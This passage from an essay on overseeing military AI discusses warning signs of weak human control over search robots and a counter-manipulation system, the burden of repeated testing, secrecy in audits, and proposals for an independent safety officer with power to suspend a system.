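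Armed forces could collect that evidence themselves, but their testing offices would need enough staff. In the United States, deployment is far ahead of independent testing, according to War on the Rocks. The defence secretary cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office by about half in May 2025. The department's Responsible AI Office took on some of the checking of AI systems, but it lacked the capacity and then lost staff too.

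### Warning signs during use

Between formal tests, routine records can show that a team is losing control. The table applies five warning signs to the search robots and the counter-manipulation system.

| Warning sign | Search robots | Counter-manipulation system | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept nearly all advice | Soldiers never question a "room empty" report | Reviewers confirm almost every flag | How many deliberate errors do they catch? |
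| People take over without time to understand | A soldier gets control as the robot is slipping down a staircase | An official has one minute to approve an urgent takedown | How long did people need in tests? |
| Someone uses the system outside its approved setting | A unit takes the robots on a covert raid | Police use a detector of foreign campaigns on a local protest | Who allowed it, and did anyone test it there? |
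| Complaints come mainly from one group | Speakers of a minority language say that the robots ignored their calls | Most appeals concern posts in one language | What are the error rates in random samples from every group? |
| Developers update the model without a new review | New software changes how the robots detect people under rubble | A supplier replaces the language model behind the detector | How do both versions perform on the same stored cases? |

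None of these signs proves that something is wrong. Accepting 995 of 1,000 recommendations is reasonable if nearly all of them are right. But if an audit finds that 50 were wrong, people accepted at least 45 bad ones. A low number of complaints is no more reliable as a sign of good performance for robots than for the removal of posts, because a resident whom a robot overlooked may be dead and unable to complain.

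The moral operational design domain should already state where the system may operate. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (2023) argues that some tests must be repeated in each new environment, and that someone must decide when changes to a weapon make it a new weapon. That decision shouldn't rest on overall accuracy alone. Suppose an update reduces the mistakes on 1,000 stored scenes from 50 to 30, but 15 of those 30 are new. Operators who have learned to watch for the old mistakes may miss the new ones. Those 15 scenes should go into the operators' next training session, and if any involve civilians, the old version should stay in service until someone has reviewed them.

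### Obstacles to adoption

Repeated testing takes a lot of operators' time. If 20 operators each spend half a day testing every monthly update, the tests take 120 working days a year. Developers can save much of that time by running stored cases automatically and calling in operators only when the results change noticeably. Heijnen and colleagues also propose matching the effort to the risk, with more extensive moral analysis for more dangerous systems. But they define high risk mainly by how likely harm is, so a reviewer following this definition closely might neglect a weapon that rarely fails but kills many people when it does.

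Time and money also limit who can take part. Heijnen and colleagues acknowledge that some participants will fear co-optation, as a human rights group might if its presence helped a ministry defend a weapon. They also concede that the openness and harmony their method relies on are rare. They reply that the method will supply arguments and tools for involving people, and that they intend to gather experience on whom to involve and how, including citizens in a mission area. This leaves the problems to further work. A right to publish its dissent would better protect a group worried about co-optation.

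Procurement officers object that reviews take too long. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, recalls that early laser-guided bombs were technically viable well before they came into wide use, partly because of long testing cycles. A delay can also lead to deaths if the guards at the gate face car bombs without a weapon that would have stopped them. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, argues, however, that a framework covering the whole life of autonomous systems would be one of the Pentagon's most consequential steps towards a competitive advantage. He has a point where early tests prevent a costly redesign or give soldiers good reason to use the system. But in some emergencies, testing will delay something useful. A commander could then allow limited use while the tests continue, for instance only at night when the street is empty.

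Secrecy is harder to overcome. Heijnen and colleagues say their method makes the ethical, legal and societal aspects of a system explicit, comparable and auditable, but an audit that only the weapon's owner can read does little for public trust. Auditors with security clearance could examine the full results and publish a short statement of what they tested, whether the system met its requirements and whether the armed forces kept using it. The statement would reveal little to an enemy, though the public would still have to trust the auditors.

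Even a good review achieves little if nobody has the authority to stop the system. Heijnen and colleagues write that stakeholders need the right information in time and the power to act on it, and that people with an overview of the system should direct the reviews. They do not specify who could overrule a commander who wants to keep the guns. Ingvild Bode, the political scientist who leads AutoPractices, told an informal UN exchange in June 2026 that armed forces should set up channels for passing concerns and risks along the chain of command. Bode (2026) adds that feedback depends on an organisational culture open to it. A guard can use such a channel to report the taxi shooting, but the guns stay on until someone higher up responds.

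Van Diggelen and colleagues compare research on human control with safety research, which developed after dangerous machines such as cars and aircraft and produced safety officers, training programmes and legal standards. Military AI could borrow the safety officer, as long as this person doesn't report to the office that bought the system and can suspend its use without first proving that it caused harm. The system's approval could also expire after a fixed period or a major update unless the officer renews it. The guns would then be switched off without the guard having to persuade anyone, and the base commander would have to justify switching them back on.
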